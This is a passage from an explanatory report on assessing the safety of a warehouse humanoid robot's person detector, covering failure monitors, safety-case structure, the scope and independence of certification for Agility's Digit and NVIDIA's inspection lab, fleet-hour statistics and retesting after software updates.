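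| Share of failures caught | False alarms, as a share of frames without a miss | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in almost four frames out of five, and its alarms would be hardly more informative than picking frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a lightweight extra signal, not a safety mechanism. The missed road users included pedestrians, but the study counts them together with cars, trucks and bicycles, so it does not show how well the monitor would work for people alone.

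Two thresholds can reduce needless stops. In the calibration example, a threshold at the 81st smallest score gives about 40 false alarms a shift, and one at the 96th gives about ten. The robot could slow down at the lower threshold and stop only at the higher one.

A low rate of unnecessary stops can partly reflect missed detections. Taiwo and Ekechi found that perception errors slightly reduced this rate in their pedestrian tests, because a missed pedestrian cannot trigger a stop. The assessor needs the rates of both unnecessary stops and missed detections from the same runs, at the same threshold.

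The warehouse robot's target is to miss at most one kneeling worker in 40,000. The example detector misses every kneeling worker, so the monitor alone would have to catch 99.9975% of those misses in time. None of the monitors described here comes close to that, so a monitor can add to a separate safety channel but not replace it.

### Blind spots shared with the detector

A monitor that uses the detector's activations may miss the same people the detector misses. If a worker in dark clothing produces the same activations as an empty aisle, no calculation based on those activations can tell the two apart.

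The evidence only partly supports this objection. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results from the detector's early and middle layers, with an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.637 from a later layer. A detector can therefore miss a person in its output but still hold traces of them in its early layers, which a monitor can use. But 0.704 is a weak result, and the OpenVLA classifier's drop from 0.972 to 0.689 suggests that such traces change with the kind of disturbance.

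Adding a second model helps with some of the remaining cases. Zimmermann and colleagues got better results from combining the detector with DINO than from DINO alone. But both models receive the same image, so if low sun has washed the worker out of it, the second model can't detect the worker either.

An independent sensor is a stronger answer, because a laser scanner can register a worker whom the camera cannot. The benefit depends on how many causes the two sensors share. Suppose the camera system misses one worker in 100 and the scanner one in 40. If the misses are independent, both fail together once in 4,000 encounters. If half of the camera's misses happen behind racks that also block the scanner, the rate becomes

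0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.025) ≈ 0.0051,

or about one in 195. Dust, a shared power supply or a common clock can have the same effect. *Physical AI* draws the same lesson for safeguards in general and recommends testing them both separately and together.

The monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts as possible failures, and adds that protection on the robot itself has to keep working when a central monitor or remote service is unavailable. If the monitor runs on a server, the assessor should disconnect the network during a test and check that the robot still stops for people.

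The most direct way to test whether the monitor shares a blind spot with the detector is to run it on recordings of every trial encounter in which the detector missed someone, and count how often the alarm comes in time. The team should also run it on encounters in which the detector worked, and compare the results with those of a monitor that raises the same number of alarms at random. If the monitor does no better than the random one on kneeling workers, it shares the detector's blind spot for them, however well it performs on average.

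## Judging the safety case and repeating the assessment after changes

By the end of testing, an assessor may have a hazard table, thousands of trial results, a scanner certificate and months of monitoring records. A safety case joins these in a structured argument that the robot is safe enough to share an aisle with people, which none of them shows alone. The assessor can then check each step of the argument and find those with too little support.

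### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the camera misses at most one kneeling worker in 1,000". The evidence for it might be 3,000 trials without a miss. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim: the people in the trials resembled the staff, the trials were independent, and the robot in the aisle runs the software that the team tested. Without the argument, a large set of test reports can seem like stronger evidence than it is.

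UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It was written mainly for self-driving vehicles, but a humanoid manufacturer can use the same method. The standard lists topics that the manufacturer must address or justify leaving out. Like the robot standards, it sets no maximum miss rate, but it requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use to check whether a claim still holds. For kneeling workers, one indicator could be how often the scanner detects a person whom the camera has missed.

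AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021, covers learned components in more detail. It has six stages, and each produces its own part of the argument.

| AMLAS stage | Question for the person detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | What does the robot need from the detector, and in which conditions? |
| Requirements | What miss rate and detection distance must it achieve, and in how little light? |
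| Data | Do the images include enough kneeling, hooded and half-hidden workers, with correct labels? |
| Training | Why did the team choose this model and this threshold? |
| Verification | Does the detector meet the requirements on data that its developers never had? |
| Deployment | Does it still meet them with the robot's own camera and computer? |

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It can support the claim about the camera's miss rate, but the rest of the safety case has to show that this rate is low enough and that the robot stops in time.

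### A short safety case for the warehouse robot

The main claim for the example robot could be: "In the declared conditions, the robot detects people early enough to stop before contact, and misses at most one kneeling worker in 40,000." Six smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A. The declared conditions match the real aisle | A week of observation, including nights | Someone may leave a pallet in the walkway |
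| B. The robot can stop within 2.16 m | Stops in mid-stride with the heaviest box | The team may have tested only a new robot |
| C. The camera misses at most one kneeling worker in 1,000 | 3,000 trials without a miss | A few people may have done most of the trials |
| D. The scanner misses at most one in 40 | 120 trials without a miss | The robot tilts the scanner as it walks |
| E. The camera and scanner do not miss people for the same reason | Joint tests behind racks and in dust | Shared causes are hard to rule out |
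| F. Claims A to E stay true in use | Monitoring, service records and near-miss reports | A miss without contact may leave no record |

Claim E is the weakest link. If misses are independent, the rates in C and D multiply to exactly one in 40,000, which leaves no margin. If just 10% of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the scanner, the combined rate becomes

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.025) ≈ 0.00012,

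or about one in 8,200, almost five times the limit. The manufacturer needs a better camera, a better scanner or strong evidence that shared causes are very rare.

The statistical limits in C and D each have 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. To be 95% confident that both hold, the team could test each to 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 camera trials and 146 scanner trials without a miss.

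### How to read a certificate

A valid certificate may support only one small claim in the safety case, so the assessor should compare its scope with the robot, place and software being assessed.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does it cover a product line or one robot at one site? | A result from one site may not apply elsewhere |
| Does it cover the hardware or the learned model? | A reliable computer can run a detector that misses people |
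| Which operating conditions does it include? | Barriers may have kept people out of the robot's way |
| Which software version does it cover? | Later training can change any detection result |
| Who did the work, and who paid? | The assessor may gain from a favourable result |

Manufacturers commonly pay for their own assessments, so payment alone does not discredit an assessment. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020 Handbook* (2021), a training course on the international standard for inspection bodies, lists more specific risks. An inspector may depend too heavily on one client's fees, review their own organisation's work, or trust a familiar client instead of asking for evidence. The standard also bars inspection bodies from paying staff in a way that influences results.

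### The field evaluation of Digit

Agility Robotics reports in *Beyond the Hype* that its humanoid Digit passed a field evaluation by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA recognises. The evaluation took place at an online retail customer's fulfilment site and covered mechanical, electric-shock and "interaction" hazards. Agility does not say which laboratory did the evaluation, when it took place, which software version the robot ran or who paid. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, identifies the robot as Digit 4.

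Field evaluations suit custom-built or modified equipment that has no product certification. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Field Evaluations & Labeling* (2019), the evaluator reviews the construction, runs some non-destructive tests and checks warnings, interlocks and emergency stops. If the equipment passes, the evaluator labels it and issues a detailed report, with a copy to the local authority responsible for approving the equipment. An assessor should ask Agility or its customer for that report.

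The result of a field evaluation applies to little beyond the robot and site the laboratory examined. SGS's *Safety Meets Customization* (2025) explains that a field evaluation is a one-time assessment of one piece of equipment where it is installed, whereas product certification includes regular audits of later units. SGS also notes that OSHA's recognition covers a laboratory's product testing and certification, and that field evaluation needs a separate accreditation. SGS has a commercial interest because it sells both services, but an assessor can check its description of OSHA's recognition against OSHA's rules.

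Agility acknowledges that the evaluation is site-specific, but also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset" and "ready for real-world applications". "Regulatory-approved" is misleading because the United States has no federal approval process for humanoids. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a sales page with the same title, offers "safe, certified fleets", although passing one field evaluation does not certify a fleet.

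The evaluation is also weak evidence about person detection. Agility Robotics states that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory, Digit could not detect people nearby, according to *Agility's Digit Humanoid Robots Fetch and Carry Bins*. The company's launch announcement, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, lists safe human detection among the features that Digit 5 adds after the evaluation. In the warehouse robot's safety case, a similar evaluation could support claims about wiring, guards and emergency stops, but it could not support any of claims A to F unless its report included the relevant tests.

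Digit 5 will need its own safety evidence. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer describes the robot's computer as part of a safety dossier that the company is still building.

### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

Agility is using NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to prepare that evidence. The lab checks whether a partner has correctly built NVIDIA's safety hardware and software into its product. According to NVIDIA, the inspectors share their checklists at the start, end each audit with a list of open points, and then issue a report. The partner takes the report and an inspection certificate to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which makes the final decision.

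NVIDIA's laboratory may find integration mistakes earlier than an outside certifier would, because NVIDIA's engineers know their own platform better. NVIDIA also argues that partners save time and money because nobody has to evaluate the platform from scratch for each robot. The accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes this as independent verification that the laboratory works competently, consistently and impartially. The accreditation does not cover the robots that the laboratory inspects.

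The concern about independence comes from the laboratory's status. The scope attached to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes it as a "Type C (second party) body". IAS explains that a Type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies the items it inspects, and that its inspections do not count as third-party inspections. The standard requires safeguards, such as normally barring the same person from both designing and inspecting an item. These safeguards reduce the risk, but NVIDIA still sells the platform and benefits when its partners' robots obtain certificates.

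OSHA has a stricter rule for the laboratories it recognises. Its *CPL 01-00-004* cites a regulation requiring them to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose equipment they test, although OSHA's policy focuses on how well a laboratory controls risks to its impartiality. The new edition of the inspection standard uses only "Type A" and "Type non-A", according to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*, so a future NVIDIA certificate may no longer show the letter C.

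The outside certifier is the main protection against bias, if it does its own checking. Reynolds & Moore, a functional safety firm, announced that RMAI, which validates AI models, had joined the laboratory's network of certification bodies and "welcomes the result" of its inspections. This does not show that RMAI would accept a result unchecked, but an assessor should still ask which of NVIDIA's findings the certifier verified and which it accepted without checking. Commercial pressure may grow if *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) is right about NVIDIA's aim.

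The inspection's scope matters as much as its independence. Every method listed in the June 2025 version of the scope is a review of documents. For robots, the scope covers the reliability of control systems and requirements for AI in safety functions, but it lists ISO 21448, the standard on performance insufficiencies, only for NVIDIA's car platform. The AI requirements may cover part of this gap, though one of their two reference documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469, offers only guidance.

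An NVIDIA inspection certificate could therefore be good evidence that a robot's computer and stop logic fit together as intended. It would not show how often the detector misses a kneeling worker unless the inspected documents included suitable trials, and the outside certifier should examine those trials itself. The accreditation expires on 2 January 2027, before Agility expects to offer early access to Digit 5, so the assessor should check that ANAB has renewed it and get the current scope.

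### What 65,000 fleet hours can show

Agility reports that Digit 4 has worked for more than 65,000 hours, but its announcement gives no count of dangerous events. Suppose there were none. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound is

3 / 65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour,

or about 5 dangerous events in 100,000 hours. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take 3 million hours without an event, about 46 times as many.

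Even this bound holds only if all the hours came from the same version of the robot in similar conditions. If the fleet had spent equal time on six software versions, each would have about 10,800 hours, and the upper bound for the latest version alone would be about 28 events in 100,000 hours. Digit 5 also has new legs, a new computer and a new system for detecting people.

The larger problem is that hours of operation behind barriers provide little evidence about work among people. The number of encounters with people is a better measure. In the example aisle, 65,000 hours would include about 13,000 encounters with kneeling workers. If the robot missed none of them, its miss rate could still be as high as one in 4,300, well above the limit of one in 40,000. To show that it meets the limit, the robot would need 600,000 hours in that aisle without a miss, and an independent sensor would have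 to record any miss, including one that injured nobody.

The hours are more useful as evidence about falls. An assessor should ask how many times Digit fell, in which direction, with what load and on which software version. Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, but the assessor needs to know what counts as an incident. The company's figure of about 98% accuracy in moving 100,000 totes at one customer's site measures task performance rather than safety.

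### Changes that require a new assessment

A safety case describes one version of a robot in one set of conditions. Linking each claim to its evidence helps the manufacturer find what a change affects.

| Change | Claims affected | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | C and E | Run new detector trials, then test camera and scanner together |
| Moved or replaced camera | C and E | Do the same, and measure position errors and blind spots again |
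| New site | A to F | Observe the work, then test detection and stopping there |
| New group of people | A, C, D and E | Run separate trials with that group and measure how fast they move |
| Near miss | Whichever claim proved false, and F | Stop using the robot in that condition, recreate the scene and test it |

Small changes can matter, as moving a camera did for vision-language-action models. A new group of people can affect the distance calculation as well as detection. If the warehouse starts to admit visiting children, the team has to consider that the children may run faster than the 2 m/s in the declared conditions.

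A near miss deserves attention even if one event in 65,000 hours barely changes an average, because it may reveal a posture that the detector misses every time. The team needs the images and logs to find out. According to Agility's announcement, Digit processes sensor data on the robot and sends health and diagnostic information to the company's servers. An assessor should check that the robot also keeps the images from a near miss long enough for someone to examine them.

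### Choosing which tests to repeat

After a software change, the team can narrow down the work in four steps.

1. It marks every claim that depends on the changed part.
2. It replays recordings of earlier encounters through the old and new software and compares the results encounter by encounter.
3. It runs new trials in the scenes where results changed and in the hardest scenes, with people who do not appear in the training data.
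4. It repeats a small fixed set of trials after every change, in case the analysis in step 1 was wrong.

For the warehouse robot, the fixed set could be the 16 scenes from the test plan, with 60 trials each. At two minutes a trial, this takes 32 hours. Such short tests reliably reveal only serious weaknesses.

Step 2 needs to compare which people each detector missed, as well as the totals. Suppose the old detector missed 12 people in the recordings and the new one misses eight. The new detector may have found nine of those 12 but missed five people the old one found. If the two detectors were equally good, a split of nine to five or better in the new one's favour would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The evidence of an overall improvement is therefore weak, and the five new misses need investigation. If all five people wear the same new uniform, the update has made the aisle more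 dangerous for people wearing it.

Replay also has limits. After a camera moves, old recordings show the scene from the wrong angle. And if the new software would have made the robot turn or stop earlier, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen.

### Assessing frequent updates

Repeating the full assessment for every release is the most cautious approach, but it quickly becomes impractical. For a monthly update, the 3,000 camera trials with kneeling workers alone would take 1,200 hours a year. Repeated testing also gives unsafe versions more chances to pass. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the trials without a miss. If 12 releases in a year were all at that limit, the chance that at least one would pass is

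1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates for road vehicles, has lighter requirements. The manufacturer runs an audited update process and determines whether each update affects an approved function. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. This works well when engineers can trace what a change will do, as with a change to a display, but less well for a person detector, because retraining it on images of forklifts could also change how it responds to crouching people.

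The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices agree with it in advance on a plan for changes. The plan describes the permitted changes, the tests for each and the results that a new version must achieve. A robot manufacturer could agree on a similar plan with its assessor, for example one that allows retraining the detector on images of new uniforms but not a new camera or a shorter detection distance. Setting the pass marks in advance makes a bad result harder to excuse. Each release needs fresh test data, however, because developers will gradually adapt the detector to any test set they reuse.

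*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes updating the safety case continuously with data collected during use. Similarly, Agility Robotics wants to monitor deployed models for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and drift. Such monitoring could reveal problems that the planned tests didn't cover, but only after the robot has encountered them.

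A trial in the background can provide some of that data before release. The new detector runs on the robot while the old one still controls it, and the team reviews every encounter in which their outputs differ. Ten warehouse robots would have about 3,200 encounters a day, but only about 32 with kneeling workers, so collecting 3,000 kneeling-worker encounters would take more than three months. Both detectors could also miss the same person, so the team still needs the scanner or wall cameras as a check.

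The best basis for handling changes to the warehouse robot is a plan agreed in advance, combined with a background trial and a full reassessment of anything outside the plan. The manufacturer should also keep the scanner and stop logic out of the regular updates. The evidence for claims B and D then remains valid when the detector changes, so the team can concentrate on retesting C and E.
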